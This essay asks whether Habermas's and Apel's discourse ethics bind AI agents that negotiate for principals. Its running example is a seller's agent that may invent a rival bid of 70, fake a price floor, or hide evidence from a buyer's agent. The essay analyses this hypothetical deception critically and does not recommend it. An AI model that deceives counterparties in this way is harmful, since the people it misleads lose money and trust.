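# Norms presupposed by communication and argumentation among negotiating AI agents

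## What do Habermas and Apel say every speaker presupposes?

Discourse ethics holds that a moral norm is valid when everyone it affects could accept it in a free and open argument. The German philosophers Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) and Karl-Otto Apel (1922–2017) developed the theory, mainly in the 1970s and 1980s. They based it on the claim that anyone who argues thereby accepts certain norms, among them sincerity, equal standing and freedom from coercion. Both were thinking of human beings, and it is a newer question whether the claim also applies to AI systems that bargain with one another in ordinary language, or whether such systems can treat language purely as a means to a better price.

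Suppose a seller's agent tells a buyer's agent, "I cannot go below 60, and another buyer has offered 70." Both agents are AI systems, and each negotiates for a person or organisation, called its principal. Assume for now that they are speakers in the full sense, as two human brokers would be.

### Three claims in one sentence

On Habermas's account, the seller's agent also raised validity claims when it passed on the two numbers. A validity claim is something a speaker implicitly vouches for in an utterance and a hearer may challenge. Habermas counts three: the truth of what the speaker says, its normative rightness, and the speaker's sincerity.

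The seller's agent's claim to truth is that another buyer exists, that this buyer offered 70, and that something rules out a sale below 60. The buyer's agent can challenge this by asking to see the offer, or by pointing out that nothing comparable has sold for more than 55 this month. The seller's agent's claim to rightness is that it is appropriate to say this, here, to this listener. This requires that the seller has authorised it to name a limit, that nobody promised the other buyer confidentiality, and that playing one bidder off against another is acceptable in this market. The reply "You agreed to deal only with us until Friday" disputes the claim to rightness without disputing the truth of the sentence. The claim to sincerity is that the seller's agent believes what it says and means 60 as a real limit, which the buyer's agent can challenge by saying "You would take 55."

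The word "cannot" shows how closely the claims are connected. If it reports an instruction from the seller, the buyer's agent can ask for evidence of that instruction, but if it only expresses a resolve, the buyer's agent has nothing to inspect and can only judge whether the speaker is sincere. The buyer's agent also has reason to be suspicious, because a seller who really has an offer of 70 gives up 10 by selling at 60 and has little reason to mention 60 at all.

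The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* traces the theory of meaning behind this analysis to three sources. The psychologist Karl Bühler held that language represents the world, appeals to a hearer and expresses the speaker, all at once. J. L. Austin and John Searle treated speaking as a kind of action, so that "the ice is thin" may be a report or a warning. Michael Dummett proposed that we understand a sentence when we know what would entitle someone to assert it. Habermas extended Dummett's idea to all speech acts. In his view, we understand an utterance when we know what would make it acceptable, and so what sort of reasons the speaker could give for it. A speaker therefore implicitly guarantees to give reasons if asked, and the hearer is free to accept or reject the utterance. A hearer who accepts it accepts all three of the speaker's claims together.

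The weakest part of this account is the idea that there are exactly three claims. Andreas Dorschel objected that a hearer can also reject an utterance for its volume or style, and an agent might similarly discard an offer because it arrived in the wrong format. According to the encyclopedia, Habermas assumes the three claims more than he proves them. Apel uses four, adding that the utterance must have a meaning both sides can share. Joseph Heath raises a more serious objection. Perhaps only the claim to truth is part of the meaning of what we say, since a hearer can understand a claim to rightness without knowing how the speaker would justify it. The buyer's agent can understand "I cannot go below 60" without accepting any reason for the limit. Habermas needs more than the claim to truth to be part of meaning, because he wants the commitments speakers take on in talking to carry over into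 what they do next.

### Reaching understanding and getting one's way

Habermas built his social theory on this account of meaning in the two volumes of *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), after a decade as a director of a Max Planck Institute in Starnberg, Bavaria. He died in Starnberg on 14 March 2026, aged 96 (Renn 2026, *Jürgen Habermas*, obituary). He was already known for *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962), a history of how coffee houses, journals and newspapers made room for public argument, and he set out his later political theory in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992). He had surgery for a cleft palate as a child and struggled to speak fluently, and he thought this might partly explain his interest in communication (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jürgen Habermas*).

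The central distinction in the 1981 book is between communicative and strategic action. People act communicatively when they coordinate by reaching an understanding based on claims they are free to accept or reject. They act strategically when they influence others, with or without words, to reach their own ends. Strategic action is open if the actor shows this aim and concealed if the actor hides it. The seller's agent could use its one sentence in either way. It acts communicatively if it offers both figures as information the buyer's agent may check, and wants a higher bid only if the buyer's agent is convinced. It acts strategically if it gives the figures only to push the bid up. An agent that announces "I want the highest price I can get, and I will not discuss my limit" is openly strategic. An agent that has invented the rival bidder is hiding its aim, and this works only as long as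 the buyer's agent takes the sentence for an honest report. Habermas concluded that strategic speech is parasitic on communicative speech, but most commentators think he failed to establish this.

Habermas had some trouble defining communicative action. His first definition required participants to pursue only the aims of the speech act itself, such as getting an assertion understood and accepted. That is too strict, since people nearly always talk for some further purpose. A later version allows further purposes, provided that the speaker seeks understanding without reservation and achieves the further purpose through that understanding. An honest negotiating agent can meet this condition if it seeks a high price but says only what it can back up and leaves the listener to decide.

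Habermas also came to distinguish a weak form of communicative action, in which speakers rely on claims about how things are, from a strong form, in which they appeal to shared norms that bind their wills. If the buyer's agent raises its bid after checking that the offer of 70 is genuine, the two agents have coordinated in the weak form. They use the strong form if they settle on 65 because both believe that splitting the difference is fair. Much of the dispute over machines is about whether the weak form could exist without the strong one.

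Habermas describes strategic actors as egocentric, each calculating his own success and cooperating only as far as it benefits him. This description fits negotiating agents badly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, James Johnson, Heath, Uwe Steinhoff and Adrian Blau have all pointed out that strategic action doesn't require selfishness or rule out stable cooperation. The seller's agent, for example, may have no interests of its own and work entirely for its principal, yet still treat the buyer's agent as an obstacle to get around. Its conduct is strategic because of how it deals with the listener, regardless of who benefits.

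Agreement by itself does not show that the parties acted communicatively. Apel made this point in a 1985 essay, published in English in Benhabib and Dallmayr's *The Communicative Ethics Controversy* (1990). He was responding to the philosopher Hermann Lübbe, who had argued that norms need no justification beyond the effective agreement of interested parties on some common higher goal. Apel answered that rival mafia groups can meet that standard by agreeing not to interfere with one another's drug trade. Parties who agree purely from interest silently reserve the option of breaking the deal once they can do so unpunished. They let threats count alongside reasons, and they are free to shift the burdens onto people outside the agreement. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, an extract from his book *The Inclusion of the Other*, likewise distinguishes an agreement, which the participants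 accept for reasons that convince them all, from a contract, which each accepts on the basis of his own calculation. A sale at 62 would ordinarily be a contract in this sense, even if both principals are pleased with it.

### From talk to discourse

Most conversation relies on claims that nobody questions. Discourse begins when somebody questions one and the participants argue about it, testing it by reasons alone with the aim of agreement. Habermas (1988), in *Morality and Ethical Life*, calls discourse a reflective form of communicative action. The participants stop relying on the claim and treat it as a hypothesis.

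The buyer's agent replies, "Show me the offer of 70." If the seller's agent produces the document and the two examine whether it is genuine, they have entered a discourse about truth. If they then dispute whether a seller may use a bid that the other buyer made in confidence, they have entered a practical discourse, which concerns the rightness of a norm. But the seller's agent may also ignore the request and say "58, then," and the bargaining continues without anyone having justified the claim about the other buyer. Sincerity is harder to settle through discourse than truth or rightness, because the buyer's agent may also doubt the sincerity of any further assurance from the seller's agent.

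People must take certain things for granted for an exchange to count as arguing at all. Habermas sorted these presuppositions into three levels in his 1983 essay "Discourse Ethics: Notes on a Program of Philosophical Justification", the main source for the rules.

The lowest level is logical. Speakers must not contradict themselves, and a speaker who applies a description to one case must be ready to apply it to every case that is alike in the relevant respects. An agent breaks the second rule if it calls a rival's bid "binding" when that helps its position but calls a similar bid "only indicative" when the buyer's agent cites it.

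Habermas places sincerity and accountability a level above logic and regards them as conditions of any joint search for truth. Each participant commits to asserting only what she believes and, when asked to justify an assertion, to either doing so or giving a reason for declining. So the seller's agent may withhold the other buyer's name if it gives a reason, such as "I have promised not to disclose it."

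The highest level protects the process from exclusion, inequality and force. Habermas took a list of such rules from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, which runs in paraphrase:

1. Anyone who is able to speak and act may join the discourse.
2. Everyone in it may (a) challenge any assertion, (b) put forward any assertion, and (c) voice attitudes, wishes and needs.
3. No one may use coercion, whether from within the discourse or from outside it, to keep a speaker from exercising these rights.

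Habermas offered his list of presuppositions as a sample and never published a complete one. His 1998 version has four items: nobody with something relevant to contribute is excluded, everyone has an equal chance to contribute, participants mean what they say, and they say yes or no only because of the better reasons. He often spoke of the "unforced force of the better argument".

Habermas knew that real arguments fall short of these rules. A seller's agent with a deadline to exploit, for example, will not give the buyer's agent equal time, let alone invite the other buyer to comment. But Habermas thought participants still have to proceed as if the rules were roughly met, because otherwise they could not take the outcome as a sign of who was right. If the buyer's agent learned that the seller's agent had suppressed half the evidence, it would have no reason to treat the argument about the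 offer as settled, and would reopen it. Either agent can appeal to the rules as a standard, however often both break them.

These presuppositions apply only to argument itself, at least as Habermas describes them. He calls the duty to be truthful in discourse an argumentative duty, not a moral one, and the ban on coercion covers how people exchange arguments but not how they treat each other elsewhere. On this view, an agent could follow every rule of argument while discussing whether the offer of 70 exists and then, once that was settled, bargain as hard as it liked without breaking those rules.

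### The two principles

To get from rules of argument to morality Habermas needs two further principles, which he labels (D) and (U).

According to the discourse principle (D), a norm can claim to be valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it as a participant in a practical discourse. In *Between Facts and Norms*, Habermas widened the principle to cover norms of action in general, legal as well as moral.

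Under the principle of universalisation, (U), a norm is valid only if everyone affected could freely accept the consequences and side effects that its general observance would foreseeably have for each person's interests. The 1998 wording adds people's values to their interests and requires that their acceptance be joint and uncoerced.

Both principles apply to the norms under which agents bargain and don't determine whether the goods should sell for 62 or 66. One such norm might let any agent invent a rival bid whenever this helps its principal. Under (U), one asks what would happen if all agents did this. Buyers' agents would presumably stop believing reports of other offers, and sellers with genuine offers could no longer benefit from them. Honest sellers would have good grounds to reject the norm, and so would buyers who had overpaid before the practice became known. The people with a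 say include both principals and the other buyer, none of whom took part in the exchange.

Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative is a similar requirement, that we act only on maxims we could will as universal laws. Each person can apply Kant's test alone, but Habermas wants the people concerned to carry it out together, because he doubts that anyone can reliably imagine how a rule looks to someone with a different life. He hoped to derive (U) from the rules of discourse and an idea of what it means to justify a norm, but hardly any reader, sympathetic or hostile, thinks the derivation works.

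### Where Apel and Habermas part

The two men agree about most of the rules. They disagree about how firmly the rules stand.

Apel wanted an ultimate justification (*Letztbegründung*) of moral norms. He first argued for one in a 1973 paper, the same year as his two-volume *Transformation der Philosophie*. He accepted the usual objection that no principle can have a final proof, because a chain of proofs either never ends, goes in a circle or stops at a dogma. But he thought this objection rested on the assumption that justifying something always means deriving it from something else. Using his own method, transcendental pragmatics, he looked for norms that no one who argues can deny without relying on them. Anyone who disputes such a norm commits a performative contradiction, a conflict between what a speaker asserts and what the act of asserting it presupposes. *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel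 and Habermas. A Realistic Relaunch* calls this the strong programme.

Habermas uses the same test only to find the rules, not to prove them. In what he calls rational reconstruction, the philosopher tries to make explicit what competent speakers already know how to do, and may get it wrong, much as a grammarian may misstate a rule that every native speaker follows. The presuppositions are unavoidable only in a weak sense, which rests on empirical premises about human beings. People in modern societies have no substitute for language when they coordinate their lives and pass on a culture, and Habermas believed that every society has some form of argument and nothing that can replace it.

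Apel replied, in a note to his 1985 essay, that he accepted the point about human beings but that a sceptic may treat it as a mere fact and feel no obligation. He also argued that anyone who seriously asks how to settle a conflict rightly has already accepted that reasons should settle it, so the ethics of discourse applies to practical conflicts as well as academic discussions. Habermas denied that any moral obligation follows directly from the presuppositions of argument.

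The difference matters a good deal for machines. Apel's argument, if it is sound, applies to anything that argues, whatever its makeup or origin. Habermas's depends on facts about creatures who cannot live together without talking. His 1988 article describes morality as a safety device for beings who are vulnerable because they become individuals only by growing up among others. An AI agent may not have grown up this way, and it may be able to coordinate without giving reasons. So if Apel's stronger argument fails, someone who doubts that the norms bind such agents can challenge Habermas more easily than Apel.

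### Negotiating agents and three questions about them

A negotiating agent is an AI system that exchanges offers, claims and reasons with others to reach a deal, for itself or for a principal. A program that buys server capacity for a company counts, as does one that haggles over a used car, whether or not it understands anything. Its descendants are the later generations that arise from it. Developers may train a successor on records of past deals, rewarding whatever raised profit, and firms may copy agents that do well and retire those that do badly. Over many rounds, this could change how agents talk even if nobody decided that it should, so a finding about today's agents may not hold for their descendants.

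Three questions about all these agents are easy to confuse: whether they *must presuppose* the norms of argument, whether they *will follow* them, and whether they *ought to*.

Whether the agents must presuppose the norms is a question about what arguing is, so checking whether they lie would not answer it. Habermas and Apel expect people to lie, and they hold that even a liar claims to be sincere. On their view, the seller's agent could lie about the offer of 70 and still presuppose that speakers should be sincere. Perfect honesty would not show that an agent presupposes this, since it might report only genuine offers because its developers rewarded it for doing so.

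Whether the agents will follow the norms depends on incentives, training and the surrounding market, so observation and experiment are relevant to that question. Apel recognised that someone can accept a norm without acting on it. In his essay in Benhabib and Dallmayr's collection, he wrote that two politicians negotiating over disarmament may both accept the ethics of discourse in good faith, yet neither can be certain that the other does. Each is responsible for the people he represents, so neither may simply rely on the other's candour. The buyer's agent is in much the same position when it hears about the other buyer.

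Whether the agents ought to follow the norms is a moral question about the agents themselves if they can have duties, and otherwise about the people who build and deploy them. Finding out whether the agents presuppose the norms would not settle it. The dispute over how far the norms apply shows that the question would remain open even if they did. If they didn't, the buyer who lost money over an offer the agent made up would still have a complaint against somebody.

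## Does anyone who argues against these norms contradict themselves?

Apel thought the norms of argument bind everyone who argues, because nobody can argue against them without relying on them. Someone who tries commits a performative contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a sentence from G. E. Moore: "It is raining but I don't believe it." The sentence is logically consistent, since it may be raining while the speaker believes it is dry. The contradiction arises only when someone asserts it, because a person who asserts that it is raining also claims to believe it.

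Philosophers have also applied the test to whole theories. Michalska (2019), in *Does Philosophy Require De-Transcendentalization?*, applies it to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explains conduct without appealing to people's reasons. A behaviourist who designs an experiment assumes that she is free to intervene and can learn from the outcome. According to her theory, the people she studies lack this freedom and insight, so she must lack them too, since she is also a person.

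Neither Apel nor Habermas explained in much detail how argument settles a disputed claim, so it is hard to tell which norms the test protects. Kettner (2017) supplies the missing steps for Apel's account in *Argumentative Discourse*.

### What argument is for

People argue for many purposes, such as fighting, insulting, keeping the upper hand, persuading, or putting their beliefs on record. Kettner looks instead for a constitutive aim, one that people could not drop without ruining the practice. He calls such an aim normatively constitutive if competent participants know that they all ought to pursue it for the practice to stay worthwhile. He finds that argument aims at agreement about the merits of disputed claims, reached because the participants respond to reasons.

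Agreement in this sense need not be unanimous. Suppose the seller's agent and the buyer's agent never settle whether an emailed bid of 70 counts as a firm offer. If each now understands which facts and standards the other relies on, they have turned what Kettner calls brute disagreement into reflective disagreement, which he counts as a success.

He gives two reasons for thinking that this is the aim. First, other ways of ending a dispute, such as silencing the sceptic, buying approval or increasing peer pressure, don't help anyone find out whether the claim was valid. Second, nobody can coherently dispute the aim. To take a dissenter seriously, others would have to exchange reasons with her to find out who is right, which is the aim she disputes.

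The point about the dissenter shows that a discussion about the nature of argument has this aim, but not that every exchange of reasons does. Two barristers exchange reasons without hoping to convince each other, because each is addressing the judge. Kettner can fairly reply that he is defining one particular practice, which he calls argumentative discourse, and not everything in which people offer reasons. But then his conclusion applies only to that practice, and it is an open question whether two agents haggling over a price are engaged in it, even when they give reasons for their offers.

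### What the aim requires

On Kettner's account, every validity claim amounts to a claim that some reason is a good one. When people disagree about a reason, they may assess it only by other reasons that they find less doubtful at the time. If the buyer's agent stops questioning the offer of 70 because the seller's agent has threatened to walk away, it has changed its position without revising any reason. The same holds if it forgets its doubts, or drops them because other buyers have dropped theirs.

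To find out what argumentation presupposes, Kettner imagines that a condition is missing and asks whether the participants could still see themselves as working towards agreement through reasons. Some presuppositions identified this way are facts, such as that I exist and that you exist. Others are requirements on how people ought to treat one another, and the argument for discourse ethics depends on these.

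Equal standing is the most important of these norms. Each participant must treat the others as her equals in judging reasons. Otherwise, participants could dismiss any conflict of reasons by discounting whoever raised it. They also need a sufficient command of language and thought, and they must avoid open contradictions. If contradictions were allowed, no reason would count against another and there would be nothing to revise.

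Argument must also stay open. No outside authority may dictate what people discuss, when they discuss it or who takes part, unless the participants can question that authority. Experts may exclude laypeople from a specialised discussion only for reasons that those excluded could accept. No one can close a question for good, because the decision to close it needs a justification, which can also be questioned. Kettner adds that all participants share a responsibility to keep argument open where they can.

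By this standard, most commercial negotiation is at best a defective form of argument. A seller who forbids its agent to discuss the other buyer has restricted the discussion from outside, and the agent normally cannot challenge the restriction. Kettner accepts that such restrictions may be tolerable or even unavoidable in practice, and insists only that people who know about them cannot regard the outcome as based on their own insight alone.

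### Two speakers who refute themselves

These requirements, which Kettner does not present as complete, leave out sincerity, but one of his examples brings it in. A speaker maintains, without qualification, that people may assert whatever they want if they think it furthers their interests. A listener reports this to a third person, and Kettner asks whether the other two can take the speaker seriously. If the thesis were true, everyone could assert or deny anything, and it would make no sense to try to convince somebody that one belief is valid and its opposite is not. But the speaker appears to be trying to do just that. The other two have to attribute to him both the belief that he intends to make a reasoned claim and the belief that he does not.

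This contradiction is less strict than Kettner suggests. Even if people are allowed to say whatever benefits them, it doesn't follow that they always will, and someone could sincerely believe that lying is permissible. His listeners would have less reason to take his word for things, but they could still examine his arguments, whose quality doesn't depend on his motive for offering them.

The words "with no qualification" also matter, because they make the thesis cover the discussion in which the speaker defends it. A negotiator needs only a narrower rule, such as "When haggling over a price, one may assert whatever serves one's principal." Someone can honestly defend this rule in a seminar on business ethics, because it doesn't apply there. It may be a bad rule, and it might well fail Habermas's principle (U), but the person who argues for it does not contradict himself. This is a serious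 limit on the test, since the narrower rule is the one that an unscrupulous negotiating agent would follow.

In another of Kettner's examples, a speaker claims that giving and taking reasons is nothing but a power game, played to win others over to one's own convictions. The listener repeats this claim to a third person, who asks why she should believe it. She is asking for a reason that would convince her because it is a good one. If the speaker has such a reason, at least one exchange of reasons is more than a power game, so the claim is false. If he has none, she has no grounds to accept it.

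This example is more convincing because the request for a reason directly challenges the words "nothing but". The request doesn't work against milder claims. A sociologist can report that most arguments in company boardrooms serve to display rank, and support this with recordings, without undermining her own report. It also doesn't work against a cynic who puts the thesis forward as a tactic and doesn't care whether it is true. Kettner would say that, for those who want to continue the argument, the cynic has dropped out of it, and the cynic may well agree.

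It is even harder to refute a seller's agent that treats every exchange as a means to a better price but never asserts a general view about argument. A performative contradiction requires a claim that conflicts with what making it presupposes, and this agent has only said "Another buyer has offered 70." If that statement is false, whether it still relies on the norm it breaks depends on how deception works, which is a separate argument.

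### Unavoidable, but valid?

Apel's argument is of a kind that goes back to Kant. Such arguments start from something the sceptic cannot deny, such as that she has experiences or that she is arguing, and then identify a necessary condition for it. Kettner observes that their logical form is quite ordinary: P is true, P could not be true without Q, so Q is true.

In "Transcendental Arguments" (1968), the philosopher Barry Stroud objected that all arguments of this kind show at most that people have to *believe* the condition holds, and what they have to believe may still be false. Similarly, nobody can properly assert Moore's sentence, yet it is often true. Applied to Apel, the objection is that arguers may have to treat one another as equals while they argue, even if it isn't true that they ought to.

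Kettner accepts this gap for ordinary factual matters. People who examine the evidence for an offer of 70 may all accept it and all be wrong. But he denies that the gap exists for the presuppositions of argument. He and Apel hold that a norm's validity consists only in what people could establish by reasoning together. Doubting a norm requires reasoning, so if everyone who reasons acknowledges the norm, there is no further standard by which it could be invalid.

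The reply depends entirely on that theory of validity, and many philosophers reject it. Moral realists, for example, think that a norm's validity doesn't depend on what any community of reasoners could agree on. Apel's argument was attractive because it needed only premises the sceptic had already accepted by arguing, and nobody accepts a contested theory of validity merely by joining a discussion. Still, the gap matters less for norms than for facts. If every participant must accept a norm to take part, each has little ground for complaint when the others hold her to it during the discussion. That justifies criticising an agent for shouting down an objection while claiming to weigh it, but it doesn't show that the norm is valid for anyone who isn't arguing.

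Hans Albert, a German follower of Karl Popper, attacked the idea of an ultimate justification. In his *Treatise on Critical Reason*, also from 1968, he argued that no chain of proofs can end satisfactorily. He called this problem the Münchhausen trilemma, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Apel replied that he was not deriving anything. He also argued that anyone who says every claim is open to criticism must have some idea of what counts as criticism, and cannot doubt all the rules of criticism at once.

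The charge of self-contradiction is a good answer to someone who claims to doubt everything, but a weaker defence of any particular list of rules. People can be mistaken about what they rely on, and the lists that Apel, Habermas and Kettner drew up differ. Kettner's requirement of openness even seems to favour Albert, since it forbids anyone to place a reason beyond re-examination. Apel's followers can reply that any re-examination would have to rely on the same norms. That may be so, but whoever carries it out might still find that an earlier philosopher described those norms wrongly.

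### Refusing to take part

Even if these norms are unavoidable for anyone who argues, one can still ask why anyone should care about being an arguer. "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), by David Enoch, raises the parallel question about action. It criticizes constitutivists, philosophers such as Christine Korsgaard who derive norms from what it is to be an agent. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks the aims that supposedly make something an agent. If told that it isn't an agent, the shmagent can reply that it is content to be a shmagent. Similarly, the rules of chess apply to anyone who plays, but they don't give anyone a reason to play. To answer the shmagent, constitutivists would need to show that there is a reason to be an agent, and Enoch argues that this reason cannot come from the nature of agency.

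Kettner gives two answers to a shmagent of this kind who is indifferent to argument. The first is that anyone who willingly commits performative contradictions loses the standing of an interlocutor whom others ought to respect as an equal. If the shmagent is unmoved by this, Kettner points to a loss that does not depend on what the shmagent wants. If people in general permitted such contradictions, everyone would lose an impartial way to settle conflicting claims, and with it the chance to keep improving the stock of reasons that people can share. He admits that one might be willing to accept this loss, but says that one cannot think it would be acceptable for any *good reason*.

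Neither answer is likely to move a purely strategic negotiator. Standing is useful to such an agent only to the extent that others believe the agent has it, so the agent has an incentive to hide its contradictions but not to avoid them. It would also lose out if argument collapsed as a shared institution, but one agent's lies do not cause that collapse, so it can profit from a dishonest claim while the honesty of others keeps the institution going. The remark about good reasons will persuade only someone who already wants to have good reasons.

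Philosophers still dispute how much Enoch's objection proves. Matthew Silverstein, in *The Shmagency Question* (2015), thinks people have considerably overestimated its force because both sides misunderstood where the authority of agency's norm comes from. In *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, Hille Paakkunainen argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if there were no reason to be an agent. Likewise, someone who is arguing might have a real reason to be sincere even though nothing required her to start arguing.

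That would keep the norms binding, but only while the argument lasts. Some constitutivists reply to Enoch that nobody can escape being an agent, since even deciding to stop acting is an action. Arguing is much easier to escape, because the seller's agent can break off the discussion about the offer of 70, say "58, then" and go on acting in every ordinary sense.

The shmagent asks *why* it should care, and a defender of Apel can reply that asking for a reason is already arguing. If an agent never asks, the defender can't use this reply to show that it contradicts itself. Aristotle met the same problem when he defended the principle of non-contradiction in the *Metaphysics*. He thought he could refute an opponent as long as the opponent said something. He compared someone who would say nothing to a plant, and thought it absurd to look for an argument against such a person.

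Apel tried to show that nobody can opt out of these norms. Habermas (2020) describes his friend's argument in *Da semântica formal à pragmática transcendental*, an essay translated into Portuguese. Apel began with scientists, who must be truthful and recognise one another as equal partners if they want knowledge. One objection is that these rules bind only people who want to do research. Apel replied that research grows out of everyday conversation, which nobody can step outside, so the norms apply to everyone. In 1983 Habermas made a similar point about a sceptic who stops arguing. The sceptic still lives among other people, and he could withdraw from everyday communication only into an isolation that would eventually destroy him.

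Both replies concern creatures who grow up and live in conversation with others. Whether AI agents could manage with some substitute for argument is partly an engineering question. If they could, they could stay out of every argument without contradicting themselves, and so escape Apel's refutation. That would not entitle them, or the people who deploy them, to do as they please. Other people may still judge an agent's conduct by norms that they can justify among themselves, just as they can condemn a thief who never discusses property, because their judgment does not rely on his having accepted anything.

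### From rules of argument to moral norms

Even for those who do argue, the rules of argument don't by themselves establish how to live. Apel thought some of these rules were moral from the start. Habermas disagrees because their purpose is to test whether claims hold up. He says that breaking them in a dispute about facts is dysfunctional, because it spoils the test, but not morally objectionable, because by itself it doesn't affect anyone's interests outside the discussion.

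Habermas thinks the same is true of discussions about right and wrong. People learn what it means for something to be obligatory from the norms they live by, and they have to bring that idea into the discussion because they cannot get it from the rules of discussion. Suppose the seller's agent hides a document while the two agents are examining the rival offer, and the buyer overpays as a result. The buyer has a moral complaint, but according to Habermas's argument it would rest on a norm against deceiving people one trades with. The rule that participants in an inquiry should be sincere explains only why the inquiry failed. In cases like this, the moral wrong is hard to separate from the failure of the inquiry, because that failure caused the buyer's loss.

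Habermas therefore needed another way to justify morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christoph Lumer found that Habermas still attempted Apel's direct justification in an early manuscript of his 1983 book. In the published version, Habermas tried instead to derive the principle of universalisation, (U). Roughly, he argued that if everyone may take part, question anything and voice their needs without coercion, and if justifying a norm means showing that people ought to follow it, then a norm will win agreement only if each person can accept how it affects their interests.

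(U) does not follow. The rules of discourse determine who may speak and protect speakers from pressure, but they don't determine what counts as a good reason for a norm. Suppose traders meet to decide whether their agents may invent rival bids. Everyone affected attends, and nobody is pressured. One trader argues that the practice speeds up deals and raises total profits, and that these gains matter more than the losses of inexperienced buyers. Another defends it as an old custom of the trade. Neither breaks a rule of discourse, yet (U) rules out the practice if the inexperienced buyers cannot accept its effects on them. To exclude these two arguments, Habermas would need to add the premise that a norm must be acceptable from the standpoint of each person's interests, which is more or less (U) itself.

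Many critics have concluded that the missing premise is moral. Seyla Benhabib, an early and largely sympathetic critic, thought (U) redundant. She proposed keeping the simpler discourse principle, (D), and supporting it openly with two moral assumptions, universal respect and egalitarian reciprocity. Logi Gunnarsson argued that Habermas fails in every attempt to derive (U) from premises that a moral sceptic must accept. The encyclopedia names only William Rehg as a possible exception to the general verdict.

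Habermas gradually retreated from his original argument. In 1983 he inferred (D) from (U), though Lumer found the connection between the two unclear. In *Between Facts and Norms* he reversed the order, inferring (U) from a broader and therefore weaker form of (D). Around the same time he strengthened (U), so he had to derive a more demanding principle from a less demanding one. By 1996 he was presenting (U) provisionally, as the hypothesis that best explains how people judge norms impartially. In 2002 Kettner wrote of the "disappearance" of the original project, which had tried to find the moral point of view in the conditions of successful communication.

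An inference to the best explanation needs something to explain, which the extra premises supply. Gordon Finlayson reads (U) in this way, and he and Konrad Ott agree that it depends on Habermas's theory of modernisation, according to which societies learn over time to judge norms by more general standards. Habermas also drew on Lawrence Kohlberg's psychology of moral development. Amy Allen objects that the theory of modernisation treats European modernity as more advanced than other ways of life, so a principle based on it cannot be presented as neutral between cultures. Another difficulty is that the extra premises concern how human societies developed and how human beings mature morally, so they give no direct reason to think that an AI agent with a different history is committed to (U).

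### Property rights from the same starting point

Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a German economist who wrote his doctorate under Habermas, used the idea of a performative contradiction to reach conclusions that neither Habermas nor Apel would have accepted. "The Ultimate Justification of Private Property" (1988) starts, as they do, from the idea that people can justify a norm only by arguing for it. A speaker has to use her own body to argue, so in Hoppe's view she presupposes that she has an exclusive right to control it, and she grants her listener the same right. Anyone who argues against self-ownership therefore contradicts himself, he argues. Since nobody could stay alive to argue without food and somewhere to stand, Hoppe adds a right to acquire unowned things by being the first to use them. He concludes in favor of a libertarian system of private property and claims that no one can consistently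 defend socialism.

His argument fails when it moves from using something to owning it. A tenant can argue in a rented room, and a prisoner can argue in a cell. While they talk, they need to be able to speak and listen without interference, but they do not need permanent and exclusive title to their bodies, let alone to land. Arguers also need to eat, but that does not show what kind of right they must have to their food.

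Apel's followers can therefore reject Hoppe's conclusion and keep the test, provided they apply it just as strictly to their own arguments. An equal right to challenge assertions during a discussion is not the same as equal standing in the market or before the law. Anyone who infers the second from the first needs a further moral premise, much as Hoppe needs one to infer that people own their bodies because they use them. Without such premises, the same method supports both a norm that lets everyone affected question how property is distributed and a rival norm that protects property from their questions.

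### A thin morality

Kettner concludes that argument itself does have a moral core, but a small one. In his view, participants ought to recognise one another as free and equal, and to take seriously how their conduct in the argument helps or harms others *in their capacity as reasoners*. That qualification narrows the duty a great deal. Misleading someone about the evidence harms her as a reasoner, but charging her a price she can barely afford does not.

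Kettner describes this core as too thin to compare with common-sense morality, for which he cites the philosopher Bernard Gert. Gert's moral rules include bans on killing, causing pain and breaking promises, and they apply whether or not anyone is having a discussion. People can choose to carry the attitude of a good arguer into the rest of their lives. Kettner calls this the ethos of argumentative discourse and plainly admires it, but he says that it is one moral outlook among several and that the presuppositions of argument do not imply it.

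The thin morality covers the two agents' discussion of whether the offer of 70 is genuine. During that discussion, the seller's agent should answer the other agent's objections on their merits and should not fabricate evidence or use threats to end the questioning. The thin morality does not require it to reveal the seller's limit or to settle on a fair price.

Only the shared responsibility to keep argument open might apply more widely, because it holds wherever participants have the power to act on it. In a negotiation between AI agents, the firms that write the agents' instructions hold most of this power. A firm that orders its agent never to discuss how it arrived at a figure rules out that discussion in advance for everyone who will deal with the agent. If the firm takes part in arguments about how agents should trade, then under Kettner's principle those it argues with have grounds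 to ask it to justify the order.

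## Does strategic speech depend on sincere speech?

A seller's agent that invents a rival offer but never defends lying escapes Apel's charge of self-contradiction, because it makes no claim about argument. Habermas has another argument, about how lies work, that would apply to this agent. He holds that speech aimed at understanding is the original mode of language and that strategic speech is parasitic on it. If he is right, even a habitual liar depends on the sincerity of others, and perhaps on a norm of sincerity too.

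The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this claim the irreducibility thesis. It reverses the usual order of explanation in the theory of action. Most theorists begin with someone who chooses means to their ends, and treat talking as one of those means. Habermas begins with people who talk to understand one another, and treats the calculating speaker as a derived case. On his view, a community whose members had only ever used language strategically could not exist.

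### Being understood and getting a result

Habermas builds the thesis from two of Austin's terms. An illocutionary act is what a speaker does *in* saying something, such as reporting, warning or promising. A perlocutionary act is what she brings about *by* saying it, such as alarming or persuading someone. When the seller's agent says that another buyer has offered 70, it reports an offer and may thereby get the buyer's agent to raise its bid.

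For Habermas, a speaker's illocutionary aim is for the hearer to understand the utterance and accept it on the basis of reasons the speaker could give. Any further effect she wants is a perlocutionary aim. He thinks a speaker can always declare her illocutionary aim, but some perlocutionary aims succeed only if she hides them. A seller can say "I am telling you that another buyer has offered 70" without undermining her report, but adding "so that you will overpay" would ruin her plan.

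So a lie has to pass for an honest report. The seller's agent has to use the words an honest agent would use and be ready for the same questions. In a passage quoted in Steinhoff's *The Philosophy of Jürgen Habermas* (2009), Habermas writes that such a speaker "feigns the intention of unreservedly pursuing his illocutionary aims". An honest agent has nothing to feign, and this difference makes the thesis attractive.

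However, it applies only to concealed strategic speech. Someone who makes an open threat isn't pretending to seek agreement, and Habermas came to accept that such threats are not illocutionary acts in his sense.

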